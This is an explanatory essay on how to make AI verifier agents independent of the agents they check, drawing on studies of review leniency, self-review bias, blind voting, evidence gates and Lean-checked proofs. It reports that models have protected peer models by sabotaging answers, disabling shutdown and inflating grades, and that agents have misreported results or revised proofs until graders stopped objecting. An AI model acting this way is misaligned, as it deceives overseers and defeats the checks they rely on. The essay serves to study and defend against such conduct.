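Claude was more lenient towards every group. The failure rate fell by the most percentage points for Anthropic's agents, which could be a sign of favouritism, but the difference between the groups was small enough to be due to chance. Proportionally, the rate fell further for OpenAI's agents than for Anthropic's. The two judges also worked in different software, so the model may not explain the whole gap. Both ranked the three groups in the same order, but an agent told only that a paper "passed review" would have learned much less than one also told which judge had passed it.

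AI reviewers have become much better at finding errors. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) tested them on papers that evaluate public policies. Early reasoning models found about 30% of the errors, the best models of February 2026 found about five in six, and in July one model found 99% in a set of papers with one error each. This is strong evidence that lenient review is not a fixed weakness of AI. But a reviewer that objected to everything would also find every error, so these rates have to be read alongside the share of objections that are valid. They also don't show whether a reviewer will report an error when it has a reason not to.

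### When a bad review has consequences

One possible reason is that the reviewing agent wants to protect the agent under review. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, a 2026 study by researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz, found that all the models tested sometimes acted to protect another model, for example by deliberately putting errors in their answers or disabling a shutdown process. The Jerusalem Post reports that models could also inflate other models' scores on grading tasks, which might save those models from automatic removal.

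Song, one of the researchers, told Fortune that the prompts didn't stress the importance of completing the assigned task (*AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, 2026). This answers one objection, because Google DeepMind researchers had found that a model's efforts to preserve itself almost disappeared when they removed such language from their tests.

*Peer preservation in LLMs* replicated the core findings with five of the models and found that they protected a peer more if they had worked well with it before. But the models protected a human employee who might lose their job about as much as an AI agent that might be shut down. They may be reluctant to harm anyone they have worked with, rather than especially loyal to other AI systems.

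Either motive could make a verifier too generous, but in ordinary review, unlike in the tests, A normally just has to run another experiment if C rejects its claim about method X. C would be under more pressure to accept the claim in a workspace that shut down agents with poor records, especially if it had worked with A for weeks. In that case, it would be safer not to tell C whose claim it is checking or what will happen to the author if the claim fails.

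### How caveats disappear

Agents can exaggerate a careful result by leaving out its limits when they summarise it. Agent A's full finding came with three limits: one training run for each version, 200 questions, and science questions only. Suppose each summary has an 80% chance of keeping each limit, independently of the others. After three successive summaries, a given limit has a 51% chance of remaining (0.8³), but the chance that all three remain is only 13%. An agent that reads only the last summary can't restore the missing limits without going back to A's post.

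Agents may also have a reason to leave out the limitations of their work. The text-only referees in the 936-agent study objected to disclosed weaknesses almost as often as to hidden ones, so an agent gained little by disclosing a weakness.

Besides the exaggerated claims that the agents' journal found, Maier reports that 68% of the 552 abstracts with no significant effect presented this as proof that there was none. A small study can easily miss a real effect, so often the correct conclusion is only that the evidence is unclear. But these figures compare a paper's claims with its own evidence and don't measure how many caveats are lost each time one agent summarises another. Researchers could measure that by giving a chain of agents a finding with several stated limits and counting how many remain at each step.

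Human authors make similar mistakes. Chen and colleagues write that their agents' methods largely preserved the models' general abilities. In their appendix, however, scores on an instruction-following test fell for all ten methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Each of those drops was within its margin of error, so the methods passed the check. But ten drops out of ten are hard to attribute to chance, and Chen and colleagues explain in the appendix that the check can rule out a collapse but can't show that abilities are unchanged.

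Changed details can also make a result look worse. Anthropic's shorter account of the April experiment describes the idea tried on Claude Sonnet 4 as the agents' "most effective method", but Wen and colleagues report that this idea had scored 0.78, while another had scored 0.97. Someone who read only the shorter account would conclude that the agents' best idea had failed at production scale, when Anthropic hadn't yet tried the best idea there.

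## How can a verifier be made independent of the agents it checks?

A verifier is independent if its mistakes coincide with those of the agent it checks, or of other verifiers, no more often than they would by chance. If agent C approves 20% of false claims in general but 50% of agent A's, and A's are no harder to check, something must link C's mistakes to A's. Both agents may run on the same model or use the same faulty data file, or C may have read A's persuasive argument before deciding.

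Making a verifier more independent helps only if it stays reasonably accurate. A verifier that decided by coin toss would make mistakes unrelated to those of the agent it checks, but its approval would be no evidence that the agent was right.

A verifier's independence depends on the evidence it sees, the context it carries over, its model family, its method and any reward it gets for approving. The verifier also needs the power to reject a claim, because otherwise its verdict may change nothing.

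### The evidence and the context

If a verifier sees only a table prepared by the agent it is checking, its verdict depends on which numbers that agent chose to include, even if the two run on different models. The verifier needs all of the agent's runs, including those the agent left out, and preferably new test questions in case the old ones leaked into the agent's training data.

Context matters most when a model reviews its own work in the same conversation. *QED* (2026), which describes a theorem-proving system, calls this context contamination, because the model's own reasoning is still in its context when it judges the proof. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect by keeping the work the same and changing only where it appeared. Models wrote patches for software problems and rated each patch's correctness from 0 to 10. When the patch appeared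 in a new conversation, as material from a user, a working patch outscored a faulty one about 99% of the time. That fell to 92% when the model rated the patch later in the original conversation, and to 89% when it wrote and rated the patch in a single response.

The drop came mainly from higher ratings for faulty patches. More reasoning didn't reliably help. Telling a model outright that it had written the patch made little difference, so hiding the author's name is no substitute for starting a new conversation.

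A fresh context had a less certain benefit when the task was to find errors. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, documents and scripts, and had Claude Opus 4.6 look for them. The score combines the share of errors found with the share of findings that were correct:

| What the reviewer could see | Score |
|---|---|
| Only the work, in a new session | 28.6% |
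| The whole original session | 27.1% |
| The work and the original request, in a new session | 23.8% |
| The whole original session and a first review | 21.7% |

The fresh session's lead held up statistically only against repeated review in the original session, and the reviews in that comparison also differed in language. The first version of Song's paper reported that a fresh session beat all three alternatives, but Song later found that two of these advantages came from one of the three runs. In another run, 92% of the descriptions of findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files. Song couldn't confirm that these descriptions were unedited model output, so he excluded them.

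The two experiments may be compatible, because Song added the errors after the model had produced the work, so they weren't the model's own mistakes. Khullar and colleagues also found much less bias when a model rated work that came from elsewhere.

### A different model family

*QED* reports that a verifier using the same model as the prover, but in a separate conversation, still missed subtle flaws in that model's proofs. Using another company's model may not help much, because errors are often almost as correlated between model families as within them.

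In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 models on nine sets of problems. They measured a verifier's gain, which is the share of accepted answers that are right minus the share of all answers that are right. If a solver is right 60% of the time, and 75% of the answers the verifier accepts are right, the gain is 15 points. The gain was generally smallest when models checked their own answers and largest when they checked answers from other model families. The more a verifier's own solutions resembled the solver's, the more often it accepted wrong answers.

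Some of this may reflect ability more than independence. When a strong model checks other families, many of the answers come from weaker models, whose mistakes are probably easier to spot. Strong models also leave fewer mistakes for a second check to find. Qwen3 models already checked their work while solving in 96% of their answers, compared with 1% to 2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models.

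*Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (Tanveer, 2026) avoided the problem of unequal solvers by giving every reviewer the same solutions. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite attempted 100 olympiad mathematics problems and got 52 right. When a reviewer rejected a solution, Gemini revised it once.

| Reviewer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
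| None | – | – | 52% |
| The same Gemini model | 41 of 48 | 18 of 52 | 58% |
| gpt-oss-20b, from another family | 27 of 48 | 1 of 52 | 64% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, a much weaker model | 2 of 48 | 0 of 52 | 52% |

Only gpt-oss-20b produced a statistically clear improvement, but its lead over self-review could be due to chance. Gemini rejected a third of its own correct answers, so it wasn't lenient when reviewing its own work.

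Which reviewer is better depends on how a team uses the verdict. By Bayes' rule, Gemini's approval multiplies the odds that an answer is right by 4.5, compared with 2.2 for approval from gpt-oss-20b. But a rejection from gpt-oss-20b multiplies the odds that an answer is wrong by about 29, compared with 2.5 for Gemini's, though the higher figure depends on a single mistaken rejection. So a library that admits whatever a reviewer approves would have done better with self-review here. Part of that advantage comes from a technical fault, because 16% of the reviews from gpt-oss-20b were unreadable and Tanveer counted them as approvals.

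Crossing families can also do harm. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5, wrote programs and reviewed both their own and each other's:

| Writer | Reviewer | Failing programs fixed | Working programs broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | Claude | 26 | 5 |
| Codex | Codex | 21 | 6 |
| Claude | Claude | 3 | 3 |
| Claude | Codex | 3 | 13 |

Codex's programs improved nearly as much when Codex reviewed them itself as when Claude did, so most of the benefit seems to come from having any review at all. Claude's programs became significantly worse after Codex reviewed them. A team that chooses a different but weaker verifier may therefore lose more in accuracy than it gains from the verifier's independence.

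Adding a second model's findings to the first's can also fail to improve a review. In *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026), combining two code reviewers' findings lowered their overall score because the second mostly added false alarms. Five models all found nothing in the same 19 of 150 samples.

### A different method

A verifier that follows another agent's steps may repeat its mistakes. The mathematics reviewer in *CausalSmith* (2026), a system for research on cause and effect, instead works out each important step from the definitions and then compares its derivation with the authoring agent's. Another referee never sees the marking criteria, because the authoring agent works towards them and could meet them all and still produce a poor result.

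If C retests method X with its own code and new questions, it checks the result but not necessarily A's explanation of it. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026) reports that models checking a solution often solved the problem themselves, confirmed that the final answer matched, and then overlooked faulty steps in the solution. If B plans to build on A's explanation of why method X works, C has to check that explanation separately.

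Meiklejohn (2026), in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 6*, recommends checking work in a different medium. For example, the coding tool Cursor can take a screenshot of the page its code produces and compare it with what the user wanted. Meiklejohn argues that this prevents an agent from making the same mistake twice, but an agent that had misunderstood the request would probably approve a screenshot of the wrong page.

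### Rewards and the power to reject

A verifier that gains from approving work has a reason to be lenient. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) reports a related problem from training, in which a model that had to write a proof and assess it in one response tended to call the proof correct even when a separate verifier easily found flaws. The developers then trained the model to assess its proofs by the verifier's standards, so that finding and fixing problems before finishing was a good way to earn a high reward.

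If a verifier is rewarded for every rejection, it could get full marks by rejecting everything. It's better to reward it for verdicts that later evidence supports, whether they approve or reject the work. The verifier also shouldn't know whether a rejection would get the agent it checks shut down, since models sometimes inflate assessments to protect a peer.

A correct rejection has no effect if A can ignore it. *Precise but Uncoupled* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of team on 4,181 hard mathematics problems. In one, a reviewer sent its criticism to the agent solving the problem. In the other, three agents discussed a shared answer and all had to approve it before submitting it.

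| | Separate reviewer | Approval by all three |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings that pointed to a real error | 86.1% | 64.4% |
| Useful criticisms after which the answer changed | 33.6% | 93.5% |
| Useful criticisms that led to a correct answer | 5.1% | 28.6% |
| Problems solved in the end | 85.2% | 89.2% |

The separate reviewer was right more often but had less effect. Requiring the solver to acknowledge each criticism lowered final accuracy, while putting the criticism into the solver's working context helped somewhat. The two teams also differed in several other ways, including how much they discussed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the approval rule.

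An inaccurate reviewer does more harm when it has more power over the answers. In Tanveer's experiment, Gemini changed only three of the 18 correct answers it had wrongly rejected, and all three became wrong. If it had changed all 18 and got them all wrong, final accuracy would have been 43%, below the 52% it achieved without any review. This is a reason to let C hold a claim back but not rewrite it, and to let A appeal, perhaps to an arbiter like the one in Anthropic's search for software flaws.

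### Checking the claim before discussing it

A team can combine several of these safeguards by controlling what C sees and when. Suppose A wants the library to accept method X. A first writes down the claim that method X raises accuracy on science questions by at least 1 point, with the exact code, data and training conditions. A can't change any of this while C is checking it.

Without freezing, A could keep adjusting its work until C stopped objecting. Dang, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping the Cognitive Well*, describe this happening when one copy of a model writes a proof and another grades it. After enough rounds of revision, the proof can still be badly wrong but contain no error that the grader considers serious. In an earlier system they discuss, the grader gave perfect marks five times to solutions for 28 of 30 problems, and most of those solutions were completely wrong.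 They traced this to a loophole in the grader's instructions. The drawback of freezing is that A has to submit a new claim even for a small correction, and ideally a new verifier should check it.

C then receives the claim and the raw materials, including the code, the data and the records of every run. It doesn't receive A's argument, A's name or anyone else's verdict. Without A's argument, C has to decide which parts of the experiment need attention, so it may notice something that A's account leaves out. But C also has to work out things A could have explained, and a fresh experiment may take as many resources as the original.

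Dang and colleagues use a similar step for proofs. Their system extracts a doubtful statement from a proof, then gives the statement and its opposite to fresh copies of the model that never see the proof. On 30 olympiad-style problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 55% with this step and 34.3% without it, even with a generous token budget. The fresh context may not explain the whole gain, since breaking a problem into smaller parts can help by itself. For method X, one verifier could look for evidence that the method helps while another looks for evidence that it doesn't.

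Withholding the argument may matter less for some models. In *What Do Rationales Communicate?* (2026), the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 largely ignored the explanations that came with answers. This protected it from corrupted explanations, but it might also ignore helpful ones.

Next, C records its verdict, its reasons and exactly what it checked, before seeing other verifiers' verdicts. In *Beyond the Strongest LLM*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had four models answer graduate-level science questions and vote on the answers. The answer that got the first vote won 54.1% of the time when votes were hidden, and 67.8% when agents could see earlier votes and the reasons for them. Some agents who saw the votes cited the majority as a reason for their choice. Showing which model had written each answer raised GPT-5's share of wins from 29.8% to 40.9%, and ties from 14.1% to 23.2%.

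Tian and colleagues measured how the votes shifted but did not measure whether open voting made the final answers less accurate. Recording verdicts separately also wastes some effort, because D may spend an hour finding a leak that C found in the first five minutes.

Discussion begins only after every verifier has recorded a verdict. C can then read A's argument, question A and compare findings with D. It may change its verdict, but the original stays on the record, so a later reader can tell three separate approvals from one approval that two other agents followed. Discussion can bring back conformity, so C should also state what new evidence changed its verdict. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, also recommends blind first votes, along with mixed models and a varied speaking order.

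### How ArcticSwarm delays agreement

Snowflake's *Inside the ArcticSwarm Architecture* (2026) describes a research system that keeps agents apart during the search as well as the review. Snowflake, a data-management company, developed it with researchers from Seoul National University and the University of Houston. They separated the agents because, in teams that chat freely, once one agent posts a plausible early lead, the others abandon their own searches and use their budgets to confirm it.

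ArcticSwarm's orchestrator can mark a search task as isolated. An agent with such a task can write to the shared bulletin board but can't read it until the task is finished. The agent then reviews other agents' findings, alongside dedicated reviewers that took no part in the search. A reviewer can verify a candidate answer, challenge it or propose an alternative. A challenge triggers new searches for rival answers.

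Snowflake's companion post *ArcticSwarm* (2026) gives the example of a company whose users have become less active. One agent finds that an outside supplier had an outage when activity fell, which looks like a complete explanation. Another agent, searching the company's own data without seeing that lead, may find that the company released faulty software in the same hour. For questions that need both databases and documents, the orchestrator won't give a final answer until the board has at least two posts with evidence from each and a reasoning agent has reconciled them.

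Snowflake's team tested four arrangements with GPT-5 on 120 of BrowseComp's web-search questions:

| Arrangement | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Agents that send one another direct messages | 56.7% |
| A single agent | 60.6% |
| One investigator and one auditor | 70.0% |
| ArcticSwarm, with isolation and later review | 73.0% |

The full system clearly beat free messaging, but it beat the simple pair by only about four questions, which could easily be luck. None of the four arrangements kept ArcticSwarm's board and reviewers while removing the isolation, so the test can't show how much of the gain came from keeping the agents apart.

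Snowflake compared the web pages that different agents opened and found that isolated agents overlapped the least, so they were looking at more varied evidence. Wen and colleagues' agents probably were too when each had its own research direction. Different pages can still repeat the same false report, so low overlap doesn't guarantee that agents' errors are independent.

On the full set of 1,266 questions, answers verified by both former searchers and dedicated reviewers were right 86.4% of the time. Answers verified only by former searchers were right 70.9% of the time, compared with 66.1% for those verified only by dedicated reviewers and 35.3% when the reviewers reached no agreement. Snowflake points out that these figures don't come from adding or removing reviewers. Easy questions are more likely to get both approvals, and agents are more likely to answer them correctly regardless of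 who reviews them.

### Measuring independence with planted errors

A team can measure the independence of its own verifiers by mixing claims it knows to be false in with ordinary ones. Suppose it plants 50 false claims, and C and D each miss 10. If their mistakes were independent, D would miss a fifth of the claims that C missed, so both would be expected to miss two. Suppose they actually both miss eight:

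| | D catches the error | D misses the error |
|---|---|---|
| C catches the error | 38 | 2 |
| C misses the error | 2 | 8 |

The error correlation compares the share of claims that both miss, p<sub>CD</sub>, with the share expected by chance:

$$r = \frac{p_{CD} - p_C\,p_D}{\sqrt{p_C(1-p_C)\,p_D(1-p_D)}} = \frac{0.16 - 0.2 \times 0.2}{0.16} = 0.75$$

D catches only 2 of the 10 errors that C misses, whereas an independent verifier with the same error rate would catch 8. At this correlation, the formula for the effective number of votes gives 1.14 for the pair.

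Fifty claims are enough to detect a link this strong. If C and D were independent, fewer than one test in 100,000 would show eight or more joint misses. A weaker link is harder to detect. Four joint misses would give a correlation of 0.25, but about one test in ten would show at least four even if the verifiers were independent.

The team should also run C twice, because even one verifier finds different errors on different runs. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) is designed to compare the overlap between two models with the overlap between two sessions of one model. In *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026), two models reviewed the same code and each found faults that the other missed, but nobody had measured how much two runs of one model would differ. The models also had different budgets, and only one could run the code, so the paper does not attribute the result to model family.

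Their paper also withdraws a result based on planted defects after correcting for clustering. Defects are clustered when they are related, such as ten in the same file. A verifier that misunderstands that file may miss all ten, so they don't count as ten separate tests.

Judges can also miss the same errors because those errors are hard for everyone. Kohli checked for this by shuffling each judge's mistakes among questions on which people disagreed to a similar degree. This kept the judges' error rates and the difficulty of the questions the same but removed any other link between the judges. The average correlation fell from 0.39 to 0.06, so difficulty, as measured by human disagreement, explained little of the original correlation.

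The planted errors should resemble those the team makes, such as a score copied from the wrong run or a test set that leaked into training. In Song's experiment, reviewers in a new session found 48% of factual errors but only 13% of errors about whether the work suited its setting, so a test with only factual errors would have made them look much better than they were. The team should also include true claims so that it can count false alarms.

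Errors planted by an outsider can show whether C and D miss the same errors, but not whether C shares A's mistakes. To test that, the team can collect claims by A that later turned out to be false and check whether C approved them more often than equally difficult false claims from other agents.

### When a blind verifier lacks context

The main objection to blind review is that C may reject sound work because it doesn't know enough about it. The verifier in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) rejected one flawed proof in nine of ten runs, but it did not approve a valid proof in any of three runs. The valid proof relied on an assumption of linearity that specialists would take for granted. When the researchers supplied this assumption and a sketch of the solution, the verifier still raised two possible flaws, but correctly dropped one after looking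 into it further. The sketch went well beyond background information, so this doesn't show that supplying the assumption alone would have been enough.

Dang and colleagues' tests of graders show what extra context can cost. They compared the graders' verdicts with human marks for 1,000 solutions:

| What the grader received | Flawed solutions accepted | Sound solutions rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Only the solution | 17.2% | 26.1% |
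| The solution and three other attempts at the problem | 26.9% | 8.8% |

When the grader could read the other attempts, it rejected far fewer sound solutions but accepted more flawed ones. The stricter grader, which couldn't read them, worked better in their system, where a mistaken rejection only meant another attempt at the problem. In a team where a mistaken rejection meant repeating a week of experiments, the more lenient grader might be better.

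The team can get some of both benefits by giving C the context after its first verdict. C judges the frozen claim without A's explanation, then reads the explanation and judges the claim again. If C rejected method X because it didn't recognise a standard way of scoring answers, A can explain the scoring and C can withdraw the objection. If C rejected it because of a leak in the data, C should keep the objection unless A's explanation shows that there was no leak.

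The frozen claim should include A's definitions and assumptions from the beginning, because C can't judge a gain in accuracy without knowing how A defined accuracy, and it can't guess an unstated assumption. C needs this context to know what to test, but seeing A's argument could lead it to A's conclusion. Even neutral background may not help, since in Song's results, reviewers who also saw the original request did no better than those who saw only the work.

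A second verifier can filter out the remaining false alarms. In OSVerify, a system described in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), one agent looks for as many possible errors in a proof as it can. Another agent examines each one separately and decides whether it is substantial, minor or not an error. In a workspace, C could list every possible problem with method X without being sure of any of them, and D could check each one before the team held back A's claim.

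## Which checks rest on something other than an agent's opinion?

An external check is a test whose outcome doesn't depend on an agent's opinion, such as running code, checking a formal proof or repeating a measurement. By contrast, a verifier gives an opinion even if it works alone, reads the raw data and runs on a different model. If an agent thinks a program works and the program crashes, the agent is wrong, however many others agree with it. But an agent can still choose the wrong test or misinterpret the result.

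| Check | What a pass establishes about method X | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Running A's code | The script finishes and produces 148 correct answers | Whether the comparison was fair |
| Scoring on unseen questions | Method X did better on questions A couldn't have tuned it to | Luck, and other kinds of question |
| Checking a formal proof | A theorem about method X follows from its assumptions | Whether the theorem says what A meant, and whether the assumptions hold |
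| Repeating the experiment | The gain appears again under similar conditions | Any fault that both experiments share |
| Trying to refute the claim | The claim survived a test on which a rival explanation predicted something else | Rival explanations that nobody tested |

### Evidence that the code ran

Agents sometimes report work that they haven't done or haven't recorded. Chen (2025), in *Evidence-Bound Autonomous Research (EviBound)*, gives the example of a report of 94.3% accuracy when the results file shows 76.2%. Chen's system, EviBound, lets a claim into the final report only if a separate record in MLflow supports it. MLflow is software that gives each experiment an identifier and stores its status, scores and files.

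EviBound has two gates. Before any code runs, the approval gate checks a contract that lists the run's identifier, the scores it must log and the files it must produce. The gate rejects contracts with missing fields or placeholders such as "TBD", and three agents must all approve. After the run, the verification gate, an ordinary program, queries MLflow to check that the run exists, that it finished and that every file is there. If the contract requires particular scores, the program also checks that they fall within the agreed ranges. The agents get at most two retries at each stage.

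Chen tried three versions on eight small computing tasks, all with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In the first, agents that were only instructed to reflect on their work and criticise it claimed success on all eight tasks, and Chen could verify none of the claims. In the version with only the verification gate, two of the eight claims were false by Chen's count. With both gates, seven tasks passed and there were no false claims. The approval gate blocked the eighth task because its contract contained placeholders. Together, the gates added about two minutes to a 24-minute job.

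The eight unverified claims may have been true, because logging was optional in that version and an agent that did the work without logging it would also have failed. Chen's figure of two false claims makes the verification gate look weaker than it was, since Chen reports that the gate rejected both, though only after the code had run. The approval gate mainly prevented wasted runs and gave the agents a chance to correct their contracts. It also blocked a task that had passed without it.

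Chen ran each version once and argues that this is enough because a record either exists or doesn't. But an agent might log its work on one run and not on the next, so eight tasks can't show how often agents leave no record.

A pass proves little about the quality of the work. One of Chen's sample contracts accepts any validation loss (a measure of error) from 0 to 5, so a poor model could pass. MLflow also stores whatever number a script sends it. If A's script miscounted the correct answers, the gate would confirm only that a finished run had logged 148.

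The audit in Google Research's *Science One Framework* reruns the submitted code and compares the result with the score in the paper. It also inspects the code for shortcuts, such as reading the file of correct answers. A later gate for coding agents, *Proof-or-Stop* (2026), requires evidence from the current version of the code, so a passed test no longer counts once an agent changes the program. *Proof-or-Stop* uses "proof" to mean evidence that satisfies the gate, "not semantic program correctness", so a program can pass every test it faces and still do the wrong thing.

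### How much unseen data is enough?

If C scores method X on questions that A has never seen, A can't have fitted the method to them. Chance can still distort the result. Suppose method X really adds 3 points and, as in A's test, changes whether the model is right on 17% of questions. With n new questions, the standard error of the measured gain is about 41/√n points. That is 2.9 points for 200 questions, nearly as large as the gain itself. C needs about 1,500 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting the gain at the usual 5% significance level.

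C also needs several training runs of each version, because a single run may do well by luck. The questions no longer count as unseen once anyone uses their scores to choose between methods, as Wen and colleagues' agents did.

### A proof by 10,000 agents

A formal proof cannot succeed by luck. The best-known example from a team of agents concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for settling whether a smoothly moving fluid always stays smooth or can reach unlimited speed within a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (September 2026) announced a proof that a fluid can break down in this way, even if it starts at rest and the force acting on it is smooth.

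OpenAI divided its agents into groups whose members could message one another. It asked some groups to prove that the fluid always stays smooth and others to prove that it can break down. Nearly 100 agents first settled a related question about fluids without viscosity in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and included that result in their prompts.

OpenAI encouraged the groups to try different approaches. Later, it used its coding tool, Codex, to gather the most useful insights from each group and put them into new prompts. The group that found the proof had received this kind of guidance and had about 10,000 agents running at once. It finished 88 hours after the first agents started. The agents sent 2.7 million messages while working on the problem. An OpenAI researcher told Quanta Magazine that the computing cost several million dollars (*AI Has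 Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*).

OpenAI doesn't describe how the agents checked one another's ideas, or how often a group pursued a false one. That would matter a great deal if their agreement were the only evidence, but GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours translating the proof into the language of the proof checker Lean and verifying it. In Lean, every step must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules of logic, and a small program tests each step, regardless of who wrote the proof or how many agents believe it. If all 10,000 agents had shared a false belief about fluids, Lean would have rejected the step that depended on it.

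The Lean files are public, so anyone can repeat the check, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*. This kind of checking used to take a great deal of work. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, estimates that people would have needed 132,800 hours to translate the 166-page paper, based on a rough guess of 800 hours a page. OpenAI's 17 hours are elapsed time rather than labour, but the difference is still very large.

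Some mathematicians now wait for Lean to check a proof before they publish it. According to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), Tristan Buckmaster, who worked on related problems with AI's help, held back one result because its verification had not finished.

### A valid proof of the wrong statement

A proof checker can't verify that a formal statement matches what its author meant. Quanta Magazine calls this check the crucial part of verification that people must still do.

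It is easy to misstate a problem in Lean, as an earlier attempt at the Navier–Stokes problem shows. In *Formalization of the Millennium Prize Problems* (Joseph, 2025), Robert Joseph shared his version on a Lean forum and asked for corrections. Within two hours, Kim Morrison pointed out that his version only required each starting condition to lead to either a smooth solution or a breakdown. The actual problem is to determine whether every starting condition leads to a smooth solution or at least one doesn't. Joseph rewrote the statement.

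Forum members found worse faults in January 2026, in the thread *Budden's claims about Navier Stokes* (Freeman, 2026). The statement required the time at which a smooth solution ends to equal infinity, but that time had to be an ordinary number, so no solution could qualify. It also gave the region of space only as a default value, which anyone writing a proof could replace with an empty region. Every condition on the fluid then holds automatically because the region contains no fluid.

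Mirek Olšák used these faults to prove, in a few lines each, that a lasting smooth solution never exists and that a breakdown never happens. Both proofs followed from the definitions but had nothing to do with real fluids.

In Google DeepMind's run with 71 conjectures, a faulty grader passed empty proofs. In this case, by contrast, the checker worked correctly but the statement was wrong, so a better checker wouldn't have helped. Tomas Skrivan, who had spotted the faults, worried that an AI system might find a trick like this and hide it in a long, impressive proof.

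A person can guard against this by reading the statement and its definitions, which are usually much shorter than the proof. This takes expertise, because even a faithful translation involves choices. For example, the official Navier–Stokes problem begins at time zero, so there is no earlier moment from which to calculate the rate of change. Google DeepMind's *Existence And Smoothness Of The Navier–Stokes Equation*, a public Lean version of the problem, deals with this by using only times from zero onwards.

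The reader also has to confirm that the proof has no gaps or extra assumptions. Lean lets an author skip a step by writing "sorry", or add the desired conclusion as an axiom. Reservoir's *Millennium Prize Problems in Lean 4* therefore accepts only proofs that contain no "sorry" and use no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones. It also warns that its current statements of two other prize problems, the Hodge conjecture and Yang–Mills, are incomplete and not valid targets.

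OpenAI says its theorem matches statements C and D of the official problem. The Rundown AI notes that two of the four official alternatives allow a smooth outside force, and that OpenAI's files include instructions for independent checking. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description, told Quanta Magazine that he was "thrilled that the problem was solved". A fault in Lean itself is possible but less likely than a badly worded statement. One reader of Computational Complexity asked people who know the software better and reports that such faults seem to matter only in examples designed to exploit them. Another thinks a large team of agents might find such a fault.

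The theorem is about equations that treat a fluid as continuous. Real fluids are made of molecules, so the proof doesn't show that water can move infinitely fast. Finding out how water behaves requires measurements.

### More analysis or a new experiment?

Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, argue that agents' success with software doesn't carry over to sciences that depend on measurement. A failed test rules out a coding agent's program, so each round leaves fewer candidates. An agent that analyses a finished dataset can leave out some of the people, adjust for other factors or try a different statistical model, and each choice may produce another plausible result without any new measurement. The list of possible explanations therefore grows, while the experiments that could shorten it aren't run.

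To demonstrate this, Fa and Culjak gave two agents the same American health survey from 2017–2018. They told one to find that people with more vitamin D in their blood have fewer symptoms of depression, and the other to find no such link. Both had to make choices that an epidemiologist could defend. Each found what it had been told to find:

| Instruction | Change in depression score per 10 nmol/L more vitamin D | 95% confidence interval |
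|---|---|---|
| Find a link | −0.045 | −0.068 to −0.023 |
| Find no link | +0.005 | −0.050 to +0.060 |

The two results conflict less than they seem to. The second agent's interval includes the first agent's estimate, so its analysis was too imprecise to rule out the link. The link is also tiny on a depression score that runs from 0 to 27. But a reader who saw only the conclusions would think one agent had found that vitamin D matters and the other that it doesn't.

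Fa and Culjak propose treating an agent's findings as hypotheses until an experiment confirms them, and publishing each claim with the best attempt to refute it. Researchers have often skipped such attempts because they take time, but agents can make them with little more effort than the original analysis, so there is less excuse for leaving them out. Fa and Culjak want publishers to require an analysis that reviewers can run, and to encourage reviewers to have an agent try to refute its main claim. They cite POPPER, an agent system that designs a series of tests for a hypothesis while limiting the rate of false positives. POPPER searches existing databases, but they want agents to design new experiments as well.

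The claim that only experiments can reduce the number of explanations is too strong. Astronomers can't experiment on stars, but they rule out theories with new observations. Existing data can also rule some out if rival theories predict different patterns in a part that nobody has examined.

An agent could also try to refute its claim ten times using tests that the claim was certain to pass. By Bayes' rule, a result that a claim and its rival predict equally well doesn't change the odds between them, so the useful tests are those for which their predictions differ. *Accelerating Quantum Materials Characterization* (Ratcliff, 2026) compared two ways of choosing such tests in simulated experiments on magnetic materials. A simple rule, which picked the measurement for which the candidate models' predictions differed most, did as well as a committee of language models. So once the candidate models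 have been specified, the choice of test needn't depend on an agent's judgement.

### A good result that the agents didn't accept

In *Collaborative AI agents for autonomous experimental research with solid-state quantum spins* (Mansouri, Kimura and colleagues, 2026), agents could make new measurements in a laboratory. They worked with defects in diamond whose spin, a magnetic property, responds to microwave pulses. The light the diamond gives off shows the average response of many spins. Each spin responds slightly differently to a pulse, and nobody knows the individual errors.

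The agent acting as principal investigator proved that researchers need exactly L² + 1 calibration settings to predict the average response to any sequence of up to L pulses that differ only in phase (the point in the wave's cycle at which a pulse begins). For three pulses, that is ten settings. The proof assumes that each spin's error stays the same throughout a sequence, which might not be true of real spins. Another agent calculated how much this matters. In a test case with six pulses and hidden spin rotations of up to about 1.2 degrees, the prediction error stayed at the level of the noise in the light measurement.

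The agents then had to test the law on real spins. Their first design used nine three-pulse sequences and five shorter ones to predict four other three-pulse sequences, the targets. The principal investigator rejected it because ordinary interpolation between the nine could predict the targets, so a correct prediction would be no evidence for the law. The new design kept only five of the three-pulse sequences. Two interpolation methods then predicted that a certain contrast between the targets would be zero, while the law predicted a nonzero contrast.

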